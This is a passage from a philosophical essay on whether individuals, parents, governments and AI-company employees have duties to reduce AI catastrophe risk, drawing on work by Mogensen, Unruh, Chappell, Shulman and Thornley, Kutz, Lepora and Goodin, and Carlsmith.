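Some critics deny that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit counts as high stakes. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to act on tiny chances has implausible consequences of its own, and that the chances may not be small enough for this to be a problem. Their example of a duty to vote supports them, since Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had only about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. But voting takes an hour,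 and it is doubtful that people would have had a duty to vote if it had taken a tenth of their income.

Other critics accept that the best option is much better but deny that we have to choose it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the first premise. One of his reasons, according to a commenter on *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, is that small benefits to different people might add up when we judge how good an outcome is but not how strong our reasons are. For example, it doesn't seem that you would have to give up $180,000 to spare each of 100 trillion future people one headache.

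Mogensen also argues that, because of the non-identity problem, we may have no duty to make future people's lives better on average, the kind of improvement Greaves and MacAskill emphasise. This argument does less to weaken the case for preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill people already alive.

It also isn't clear what makes a sacrifice comparatively minor. Compared with trillions of lives, one person's whole income and health are minor. If that is the right comparison, a non-consequentialist who accepts the argument may have to give almost as much as a utilitarian. If a sacrifice is minor only when it wouldn't much affect the giver's life, the argument establishes only a duty to make fairly small sacrifices.

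### When the future makes the demands

Philosophers often object that utilitarianism demands too much of us, usually imagining that it would tell well-off people to give most of their money to the global poor. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that this misdescribes the problem. Utilitarianism seems to imply that improving the long-term future takes priority over any duty to help people who are badly off now, once we consider how much that future might be worth. In *What does the future ask of us?*, he adds that philosophers who discussed future generations mostly asked what justice requires and largely neglected how the value of the future affects duties to do good.

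If Mogensen is right, utilitarianism can demand sacrifices even from people who would usually be thought of as recipients of aid. A nurse in Malawi, for example, might have to give up her savings if they could slightly improve humanity's prospects. Ending poverty wouldn't end these demands, because people could still do more to protect the future.

Mogensen's point also weakens a common reply to the objection. Defenders of utilitarianism often say that a rich person who complains about having to give is ignoring the much greater loss to the child who dies if he doesn't. That reply is powerful when his money would save the child's life, but less so when it would add a few seconds to each person's life expectancy or help people who may never exist.

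### Do we have a duty to make the future go best?

In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Unruh rejects the argument from stakes. She thinks it treats beneficence as a duty to do good that is limited only by permissions to protect our own interests. In her view, the duty itself is limited. We should help others often enough, but we have no general duty to choose the option that is best for them, even when the sacrifice would be small. Whom we have reason to help can depend on our commitments and relationships, as well as or instead of the number of people we could help.

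The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. He imagines that your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. You surely couldn't refuse to press it just because you'd rather support music. Now suppose a second button would help the arts, and only the one you press first will work. Some people might let you choose the arts over one life, but not if the lifeguard button would also prevent a genocide. Chappell concludes that our freedom to follow personal interests shrinks as the stakes rise.

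Unruh could accept his verdict on the first button, because the duty of rescue covers saving a drowning person when it requires no sacrifice. The genocide case is harder for her, but the button in that case is certain to work. If it had only a one in 100 million chance of preventing the genocide, and the other button would certainly save a town's only orchestra, it would be less obvious which one to press.

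Chappell also thinks philosophers overestimate how much it matters whether we call the best choice a duty, because a good person wants to act well, not only to do the minimum. Unruh replies that if helping present people and helping future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the higher stakes make. Chappell could say that the higher stakes make one choice better than the other. But longtermists who accept this answer can no longer say that someone who gives to a hospice instead is acting wrongly.

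### Ten per cent for thirty years

Leila earns $60,000 a year and gives 10% of it to AI safety for 30 years, a total of $180,000. Suppose her donations have a one in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The earlier estimates of what $1 billion achieves imply a chance of between about one in 56 million and one in 556 million.

Leila's $180,000 in gifts to AI safety would save 80 lives in expectation, at $2,250 each. The same money spent on malaria nets would save 36, at $5,000 each. If we include 100 trillion future people, her gifts to AI safety would save another million lives in expectation. But there is a 99.999999% chance that they would save nobody, and they would add about 13 seconds to the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left.

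Scanlon holds that we must prevent very bad things from happening to people if we can do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice. A contractualist who compares people one at a time would say this principle doesn't require Leila's gifts, because nobody could reasonably demand that she give up $180,000 for 13 seconds. People who need nets might have a stronger claim to some of the money. The other views differ on how much she must give and whether she must give it to AI safety.

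| View | How much must Leila give? | Where may she give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Probably far more than 10% | Only where it does the most good, which on these figures is AI safety |
| The argument from stakes | Whatever counts as a comparatively minor cost | Only to options close to the best, such as AI safety |
| *The Rules of Rescue* | Possibly as much as an effective altruist would | To the most effective cause, unless she has a good enough personal reason not to |
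| Miller and Cullity | Until giving more would threaten a good life | Probably to any of several serious causes |
| Kant and Unruh | Enough over her life, with no fixed share | AI safety, nets or a hospice |
| Contractualism, one claim at a time | Nothing for AI safety in particular | AI safety, once she has met stronger claims |

If Leila has a duty to help people in need, she may not fulfil it with gifts that will almost certainly help nobody. A man who spent his charity budget on lottery tickets and promised any jackpot to a hospital wouldn't have done his share. But we wouldn't say that about a scientist who spent her career on a cancer treatment that failed, because she was working on a serious problem and others could learn from her results. Leila's gifts are more like the scientist's work if they pay for research that other people can use, and more like the lottery tickets if they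 pay for a single project that is unlikely to succeed. In the second case, a deontologist who thinks the duty is to help people, not just to try, could ask her to spend some of the money on something more reliable.

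## Do parents, citizens and governments have special reasons to reduce AI risk?

People have some choice about which strangers to help, but much less about whether to look after their own children. An AI catastrophe would kill those children, along with everyone's friends and compatriots. Parents might therefore have a strong reason to prevent it, one that doesn't depend on adding up billions of lives.

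### What makes an obligation special

Philosophers call an obligation special if we owe it only to certain people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, anyone who knows that a woman's drink has been poisoned must warn her. But if you promised a friend to remind her that she has given up alcohol for Lent, you have an obligation that other people don't have. Besides promises, the usual grounds for special obligations are roles, such as being a teacher, and relationships, such as friendship and parenthood. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) explains that these obligations resemble constraints because they can stop us from doing the most good, but that we owe them only to people with whom we have such ties, whereas the constraint against unjust killing protects everyone.

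The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that relationships create obligations because of what it means to value them. If you value a friendship for its own sake, you see your friend's needs as giving you reasons that a stranger's needs don't. So if you have good reason to value the friendship, you have good reason to think you owe your friend more than you owe a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument implies obligations where there are none. You might have good reason to value your neighbours' reading group, but staying at home would hardly breach an obligation.

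Special obligations can also require more of us than the general duty to help. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, gives the example of a parent who may have to risk her life to save her child from a river, though she wouldn't have to for a stranger. She may also have to help her sister before a stranger whose need is more urgent. She may sometimes even be allowed to harm someone to get her child a benefit he badly needs.

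Critics object that special obligations are unfair to outsiders. If two people become friends and start putting each other first, a third person who has no friends loses out. This objection has less force against a parent who donates to AI safety, because reducing the risk of human extinction makes other people's children safer too. An outsider could still complain that the money might have bought his child a malaria net.

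### A parent's gift

Maria has $5,000 to spend and a daughter who can expect to live another 75 years. If $1 billion would cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000, as we assumed earlier, Maria's $5,000 would cut her daughter's risk by one in two billion. That would add about 1.2 seconds to her daughter's life expectancy. If putting the money towards a safer car would instead cut her daughter's risk of dying in a crash by one in 100,000, it would add more than six hours, or 20,000 times as much.

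Even if Maria cares far more about her daughter than about anyone else, that gives her just as much reason to buy the car as to support AI safety. Her special concern could matter if she were choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. But if she compared claims one at a time, she would have to give her daughter's claim more than 1.2 million times the weight of a stranger's before AI safety came first. If she added up claims instead, nearly all of the case for AI safety would depend on benefits to strangers.

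In their paper for Rethink Priorities, Fischer and his co-author argue that special ties rarely outweigh much stronger claims. They imagine that Bill maliciously threw a rock through Ann's window and owes her a repair, but could instead save a stranger, Carl, from a slow and agonising death. It seems he should save Carl. They also doubt that sharing a country could justify helping homeless people in a rich nation before far worse-off people abroad. But they think helping the homeless might come before work to prevent extinction, since it could do much more for each person. A donor who favours her compatriots may therefore have even less reason to choose AI safety.

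Partiality can also favour building AI faster. If Maria's daughter had a fatal disease that AI might cure, Maria would have a special reason to want AI developed soon. Perhaps parents are sometimes permitted to harm others for their children's sake, but it is hard to see how this could permit Maria to endanger every other child. Those children's parents would have the same sort of reason to stop her.

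### When special ties can matter

Maria would have a stronger special reason to work on AI if she could affect the risk more. Suppose she is a senator with the deciding vote on a law that would cut the risk to everyone from 10% to 9%. Voting for it would add nine months to her daughter's life expectancy, which is more than almost anything Maria could buy her would add. We would normally object to a senator who voted to benefit her own child, but Maria can't benefit her daughter without benefiting everyone else. She would have ample reason to support the law even without children, but being a parent might oblige her to risk more for it, such as her career.

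Ordinary parents can achieve more by acting together. If two million parents gave as much as Maria, they would cut every child's risk by 100 times as much as the safer car would cut her daughter's. But whatever the other parents did, Maria would protect her daughter better by buying the car. Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that common-sense morality can defeat its own aims, since every child may end up worse off if all parents put their own children first. Shulman and Thornley describe a similar problem for self-interested people in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. Many would gain from a safer world, but few would gain from working for one, because anyone who did so would bear a large share of the burden and receive a small share of the benefits.

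Parents could solve this by signing a pledge that took effect only once two million people had joined. Maria would then have promised to contribute, so she would owe the other parents her share. Governments can get the same result more reliably by taxing people.

### How much governments should spend

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these figures give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, Shulman and Thornley estimate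 that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

This may overstate the danger from AI. Ord's 10% covers catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity's potential, and in some of those, people might survive under the control of AI systems.

Shulman and Thornley recommend policies such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They expect these policies to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate what this is worth to Americans:

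- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at between about $7 million and $16.5 million, based on how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting this by 7% a year, as if all the benefits arrived after ten years, leaves $646 billion.

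About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the policies would be worth the cost even if we counted only them. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. If we assume a cut of that size, value each life at $11.8 million and use a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The calculation depends most on how much the policies would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley say only that it is plausible that the policies would lower the chance of a catastrophe during the decade by at least one in 1,000. They don't estimate how much of that reduction would come from work on AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. On their most cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

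In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and supports spending far more. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce AI risk would be worthwhile, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. By comparison, Jones estimates that the country gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

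In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but notes that Jones doesn't say who would pay. Each government might pay to protect its own citizens, but it would spend too little if it ignored the benefits to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion policy that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the policy would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

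None of this relies on counting future generations, but it still adds up benefits across people. The $646 billion is the total value of small reductions in risk for 330 million citizens. A contractualist who compares people one at a time would still put a dying patient first.

### What can each citizen demand?

We can avoid adding up benefits across people by asking whether each citizen's own benefit is worth what she pays. Shulman and Thornley's policies would cost about $1,200 per American, and on their cautious assumptions the reduction in risk is worth about $1,960 to each. The average citizen could therefore accept the tax for her own sake. A man of 95 would gain much less, and a poor family might need the $1,200 for rent, so the government would have to adjust what people paid. Even then, we would know only that the policies were better for citizens than keeping the money, and spending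 it on hospitals might be better still.

A state may also owe its citizens protection as part of its role. Thomas Hobbes held that people must obey a sovereign only as long as he can protect them. The state forbids a citizen who fears an AI company from breaking into its data centre and switching off the computers. Because it forbids her to use force in this way, it seems the state should protect her itself, and it would owe her this even if she were the only person in danger.

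The European Court of Human Rights has recognised that governments have a duty to protect people's lives. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it ruled against Turkey after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby. Officials had known about the danger and done too little. Governments know less about the danger from AI, and the court doesn't expect them to remove every risk however great the burden.

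The duty of protection gives a stronger argument for regulating AI companies than for funding research. If a citizen asks the government to stop a company from endangering her, the competing complaints come mostly from shareholders and customers, who usually have less at stake. But if she asks it to fund AI safety, she competes with patients like Donald, who will die without treatment. He is a citizen too, so the state has just as much reason to protect him, and it can do far more for him.

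A citizen has a better argument for AI spending if the money would otherwise go towards reducing some other small risk. Suppose the government spends $11.8 million on road safety for every life it expects to save, but could make her safer by spending the same money on preventing catastrophes. She could complain on her own behalf that it had chosen the less effective way to protect her. Every other citizen might have the same complaint, but hers doesn't depend on adding theirs to it. If Shulman and Thornley's estimates are roughly right, this seems to be the best argument for their policies that doesn't rely on aggregation.

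People abroad might have stronger claims to the money. Shulman and Thornley's policies would cut each American's risk of death by 5.5 in 10,000, close to the six in 10,000 that we assumed for malaria nets. When claims are this close, a government's special duty to its citizens could justify putting them first. Nets would cut young children's risk by about 25 in 10,000, though, so Fischer and his co-author could say that the children's claims come first. But AMF's shortfall for 2026 is about $200 million, or 0.05% of the cost of the policies, so the government could easily fund both.

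### Ties to earlier and later generations

Citizens may also care about humanity's future after their own deaths. Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay to protect that future. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, where a small group might survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences.

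Scheffler thinks we depend on later generations more than we realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. You wouldn't lose any years of life, but you would probably be dismayed and might see less point in doing research or having children. In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Knutzen says Scheffler thinks we are attached to humanity as a form of life with its own culture and history, and that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. This attachment might even count against a safe AI system that changed human life beyond recognition.

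Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to care about humanity's survival, but it doesn't seem to establish a duty. A man who didn't mind what happened after his death might be missing something important, but his indifference wouldn't wrong anyone. We also don't have the kind of relationship with people in 2300 that creates obligations between friends.

Kaczmarek and Beard come closer to establishing a duty by arguing that extinction would wrong people who made sacrifices for posterity. They compare this to a case in which Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and loses ten years of life as a result. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting his gift. On their view, when someone goes beyond her duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably expecting it to enable you to achieve a greater good, you wrong her if you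 fail to promote that good.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, disagrees. She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will save it for their children's education. They spend it on a new kitchen, but she doesn't think they have betrayed her trust, because they never agreed to her plan. Past generations couldn't make an agreement with us either. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray her trust but may be justified, since saving the money might require too great a sacrifice. They think we have an obligation only when our reasons are strong enough. In their view, that depends on how much more worthwhile we can make past generations' sacrifices, how much we would have to give up, and whether we are disposed to bear such burdens anyway.

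Finneron-Burns also objects that their argument assumes people benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard accept this assumption but say the duty is owed to the people who made the sacrifices, not to people who might never exist. They point out that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped avert nuclear war during a false alarm. Many of us would never have been born if the war had happened, but he still seems to have done something good for us.

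If Kaczmarek and Beard are right, an AI developer who caused human extinction would wrong people in the past as well as everyone alive. But Maria's giving $5,000 to AI safety could do very little to make past sacrifices more worthwhile, so she probably has no duty to past generations to give it. Kaczmarek and Beard's account also doesn't clearly apply to slaves and conscripts, who didn't choose their sacrifices, or to people who made sacrifices only for their own family or country.

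Kaczmarek and Beard call their view the Unfinished Business Account, but Knutzen means something different by unfinished business and doubts that we have obligations to the past. He develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that extinction would be a shame because humanity has important projects to finish. Science, for example, aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and it would be valuable to get closer to that goal. He compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the eventual victory. He thinks art is different because it has no goal to reach, though we may have other reasons to continue it.

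Knutzen claims only that unfinished projects give us some reason to prevent extinction, and he doesn't say how strong that reason is. Like Frick's reason for preserving humanity, it isn't owed to anyone in particular. It also doesn't grow without limit as the number of future lives increases, because it concerns getting closer to a goal that humanity might one day reach.

This reason could also support building AI, since AI might help us make scientific discoveries sooner. But if AI systems killed us all, they probably couldn't complete science on our behalf. Knutzen imagines people forming a beautiful pattern of lights that nobody will ever see from above, and agrees that this would be pointless. A complete theory of physics might be just as pointless if it were stored on a computer with nobody left to understand it.

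## Are the people who work at AI companies complicit in the risk?

Parents and citizens may have special reasons to reduce a danger that other people create. Someone who works at an AI company helps create the danger, though it would probably be about the same without her.

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees adds one percentage point to everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. If we divide this equally, each employee adds two in a million. That takes about 42 minutes off the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left, so nobody has much of a complaint against any one employee. Someone who adds up harms across 8 billion people will say that each employee causes 16,000 deaths in expectation. But an employee can reply that if she resigned, the company would hire somebody else. If all 5,000 can say this, none of them seems to be responsible for the danger the company imposes on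 everyone.

Philosophers who reject this conclusion often appeal to complicity, the responsibility people acquire for others' wrongs by contributing to them or taking part in them.

### Taking part and contributing

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects two common assumptions: that you are accountable for a harm only if you made a difference to it, and that you are accountable only if you could have controlled whether it happened. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes one of his main examples, the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and the firestorm they started killed around 35,000 civilians. Since 999 planes would have killed just as many, each crew could truthfully say that it made no difference. Kutz holds the crews accountable anyway, because they intentionally took part in what they did together. He doesn't consider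 each man a murderer, but he thinks each should feel regret, examine his own conduct, and perhaps support peace with Germany after the war.

Something similar can happen to one person over time. *Being implicated* describes Kim, who repeatedly fails to save money and then can't afford to repair her car. The repairs are so expensive that saving on any one occasion wouldn't have helped. She can still blame her predicament on her imprudence.

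Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that complicity requires contributing to another person's wrong. You are complicit if you contribute voluntarily and know, or should know, both that you are contributing and that the act is wrong. You don't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose. People who plan and carry out a wrong together, such as bank robbers and their getaway driver, are worse than complicit because the wrong is their own. A teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame.

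How much blame a person deserves depends on four things, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

The teller has no real choice, so she bears no responsibility and therefore no blame. The size of a contribution depends partly on how close it is to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the wrong could have happened without it. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution, while a back-up assassin who never has to fire makes a potentially essential one, because the plan might have needed him.

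The formula gives strange results if we take the multiplication literally. Suppose killing 8 billion people is 8 billion times as bad as killing one, and an office manager contributes a millionth as much as someone whose help is essential. She would then be as much to blame as a person who gave essential help with 8,000 murders. Anyone who refuses to add up harms across people will deny that badness grows this way. But we can still use the formula to compare people at the same company, since they all contribute to the same wrong.

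### If the catastrophe never happens

Kutz's principle covers wrongs as well as harms, so it can apply even if AI turns out to be safe and no one dies. If it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their agreement, as McCarthy and Hansson think, the employees of a reckless company are already taking part in a wrong. Lepora and Goodin's own précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a contribution of a causal "or potentially causal" sort, so it can also include work that never kills anyone.

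Neither account can show that the company is doing wrong. If a company lowers the total risk by taking part in the industry, there may be no wrong for its staff to be complicit in. Lepora and Goodin would judge the staff more harshly. They think aid workers who supply a warlord to stop other people starving may be choosing the lesser evil, but should still recognise that they are contributing to an evil.

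An employee who thinks the risk is negligible might say that she didn't know she was doing anything wrong. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether she should have found out. Someone whose colleagues publicly estimate a 10% chance of extinction has good reason to look into it. If she does so carefully and honestly concludes that her colleagues are mistaken, Lepora and Goodin would presumably excuse her.

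Extinction creates a further difficulty for Kutz. The Dresden crews could show regret and work for peace afterwards, but nobody would be left to do either after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. AI employees therefore have to meet beforehand whatever obligations they incur by taking part.

### Four people

Nadia develops training methods that make a company's models more capable. Owen works at the same company and tests whether its models deceive people. Grace manages the office. Petra, a university computer scientist, published a method years ago that the company now uses.

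Nadia bears the most responsibility on both accounts. She intends to do her part in building more powerful AI, and the fact that nobody at the company wants a catastrophe barely excuses her. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, even someone who buys shares in a company whose negligence kills people is morally involved. On Lepora and Goodin's account, Nadia's contribution is central, and she probably shares the company's purpose. If she helps decide what the company builds, she may count as one of the principal wrongdoers.

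Petra's method may be essential to the company's models, but she never joined the company's project, so Kutz's principle doesn't apply to her. Lepora and Goodin would say she contributed. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* discusses a similar researcher, who improves a facial recognition algorithm that others later misuse, and allows that the researcher may not be to blame. Petra isn't to blame if she had no way of knowing how companies would use her method. Her position would be different if she published an improvement tomorrow, since she now knows who will use it and couldn't take it back.

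Lepora and Goodin would blame Grace very little, because she contributes far less than Petra and the company could easily replace her. Kutz could be stricter, because Grace chose to join the organisation, though she might reply that she intends only to keep the building running. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle to people who take part knowingly, which probably includes her. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* gives another reason a person can be complicit, which is that her professional role depends on the principles by which her organisation works. This seems to fit a company lobbyist better than Grace, who could do much the same job at a dental practice.

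Owen is the hardest to judge. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that most safety work at AI companies "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning building ever larger models. If Owen's company releases a model because it passed his tests, he has helped to release it. *Genome Editing in Livestock, Complicity, and the Technological Fix Objection* considers Adam Shriver, a philosopher in a similar position. He is a vegan who wants to end factory farming, but he has advocated replacing farmed pigs and cows with animals edited to feel less pain. The paper concludes that supporting such work probably makes a person complicit in factory farming, though less so than a scientist who edits animals to produce more meat.

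Owen has a better defence than Shriver, because animals that feel less pain would still live on factory farms, whereas good enough safety research might remove the danger altogether. Suppose his work adds one in a million to each person's risk by making the models easier to sell, but removes four in a million by exposing their faults. Kutz could still ask him to account for taking part in the company's project, but he would have a good answer, because his work makes everyone safer overall.

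### George and the keener rival

Nadia might say in her defence that somebody equally good would replace her. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined a case where this defence is even stronger. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

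Williams thought this left out the important fact that George himself would be doing the research. We are specially responsible for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. George has also built his life partly around convictions that forbid this work. If he has to set them aside whenever someone else's plans make that the best option, his actions no longer express what he cares about. Williams called this requirement an attack on George's integrity.

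Few people at AI companies are in George's position. He would do good only by working less eagerly than his rival, but a company that offers Nadia a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours makes this point in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), and adds that high salaries suggest these companies are short of talented people, so Nadia might add to the staff instead of taking somebody else's place. If she replaces someone and is 5% more productive, on the earlier figures she adds one in ten million to everyone's risk, or 800 expected deaths. To be like George, she would have to work slowly on purpose and hide it from her employer. For Owen, being better than his replacement is a reason to take the job.

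Nadia might not be excused even if someone else would do exactly the same work in her place, just as Franz isn't excused by the fact that Hans would have tortured the prisoner instead. *An ethical defense of safer supply* explains the philosopher Gregory Mellema's analysis of complicity, which likewise implies that someone who sells a gun to a murderer isn't excused by the fact that the murderer could have bought one elsewhere. Lepora and Goodin could agree, but add that the seller is less to blame in that case, because the seller's contribution is less essential.

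Integrity may explain why George is allowed to refuse, but not why Nadia would be wrong to accept. A chemist who admired biological weapons wouldn't compromise his integrity by making them, and if Nadia has wanted to build superintelligence since childhood, she might compromise hers by refusing.

It also matters how much good a person could do by setting his convictions aside. In a companion case, Williams imagined Jim, who can save 19 captives from execution by shooting a twentieth himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier will shoot all 20. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, though he didn't find this as obvious as a utilitarian would. If Owen could reduce extinction risk by a whole percentage point, it would seem self-indulgent for him to refuse the job because he disliked working for an AI company. But very few jobs would let someone reduce the risk by anything close to that much.

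### Joining with open eyes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and says Anthropic might cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He thinks benefits such as better medicine don't justify the risk, and that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence rest on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

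Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because he thinks it does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also thinks he could be right to work there even if it does more harm than good, provided his own work helps. He accepts that employees usually strengthen whatever their organisation is already doing, so anyone at a harmful company needs a reason to think their own job is different. He leaves open whether such a job is also permissible by deontological standards, relying instead on a strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows at AI companies are doing the right thing.

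That won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition. One commenter complains that the essay reads like a full justification for not joining, and suggests that Carlsmith could have worked towards an international treaty instead. On Lepora and Goodin's account, his candour counts both against him and for him, because he can't plead ignorance of the danger but has made it clear that he doesn't share every purpose of the company.

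Carlsmith has also tried to stay free to disagree. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about AI in general, and he would see losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. He plans to keep enough money that he could afford to resign or see his shares in the company lose value. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asks why he would take shares at all, since someone who may have to judge whether further training is unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by saying so.

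In a guide it substantially updated in 2024, 80,000 Hours gives similar advice to people considering these jobs. It thinks some safety, security and governance roles may be among the most valuable jobs anywhere, but it recommends avoiding most others, including sales, human resources and operations, unless you trust the company enough to want it to succeed. This would rule out Grace's job at a company she distrusted, although Lepora and Goodin would hardly blame her for taking it. 80,000 Hours also tells employees to keep friends outside the company, be ready to quit, and watch for attempts to move them from safety to other work.

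*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against taking even the safety jobs. It predicts that one more researcher won't substantially improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe, and that anyone who makes an important discovery may be obliged to keep it inside the company. If Owen replies that one person makes no difference to the danger, he can't easily claim to make a difference to safety.

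### Staying, speaking up and leaving

Employees who conclude that their company is doing wrong can stay silent, object, reveal what they know or resign. Kutz mainly asks whether they still take part, while Lepora and Goodin mainly ask what they still contribute.

| What the employee does | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and says nothing | Still takes part | Still contributes, perhaps also by her silence |
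| Objects inside the company | Still takes part, but begins to answer for it | Shares less of the purpose, but contributes less only if something changes |
| Blows the whistle | Takes part until she leaves, but works against the wrong | May undo some of her contribution |
| Quits | Stops taking part, but remains accountable for what she joined in | Adds nothing new, but her earlier work remains |

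People can contribute to wrongdoing by staying silent. On Lepora and Goodin's account, someone who quietly tolerates a crime becomes complicit if the criminals offend again because they know she won't report them. An engineer who finds that a model has failed a safety test is complicit in the same way if her managers release it because they expect her to keep quiet.

In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (2024), Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues apply the account to doctors at fertility clinics that promote expensive extra treatments without good evidence. They think a complicit doctor owes some meaningful response, such as challenging the clinic, reducing her own role, or openly explaining and justifying what she is doing while raising her concerns. Whether she is to blame overall depends on how she responds. They don't require doctors to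 risk their careers, but human extinction is so much worse than an unnecessary fertility treatment that it might be fair to ask more of Nadia.

A whistle-blower achieves most when a company is hiding something. Several AI companies already admit their technology could be catastrophic, so Nadia would add little by repeating this to a journalist, but could add a lot by revealing a failed test. Contracts may discourage her. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former staff asked for protection from retaliation, and said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI also used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

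Resigning doesn't cancel what a person has already done. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of a man who helps plan a robbery and then backs out. He joined the conspiracy and contributed to the robbery, even though he isn't one of the robbers. Similarly, if Nadia resigns, the company will keep using her training methods.

Resignations can also have unwelcome effects. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left because they felt the company didn't support their work. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly hadn't provided it. The resignations drew attention to the problem, but OpenAI then dissolved the team. An earlier group of seven left OpenAI in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. They no longer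 contributed to the risk from OpenAI, but Carlsmith thinks Anthropic could cause human extinction.

On either account, Nadia would reduce her complicity by quitting, unless she took the same skills to a competitor. Kutz might say the same about Owen. But if someone less careful would replace Owen, his quitting would leave everyone in slightly more danger.

People can leave an AI company and still have influence. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left to found a research group that forecasts the future of AI. It also reports that OpenAI made clarifications and commitments after current employees raised concerns about its political activities.

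### Does it help to sign a letter?

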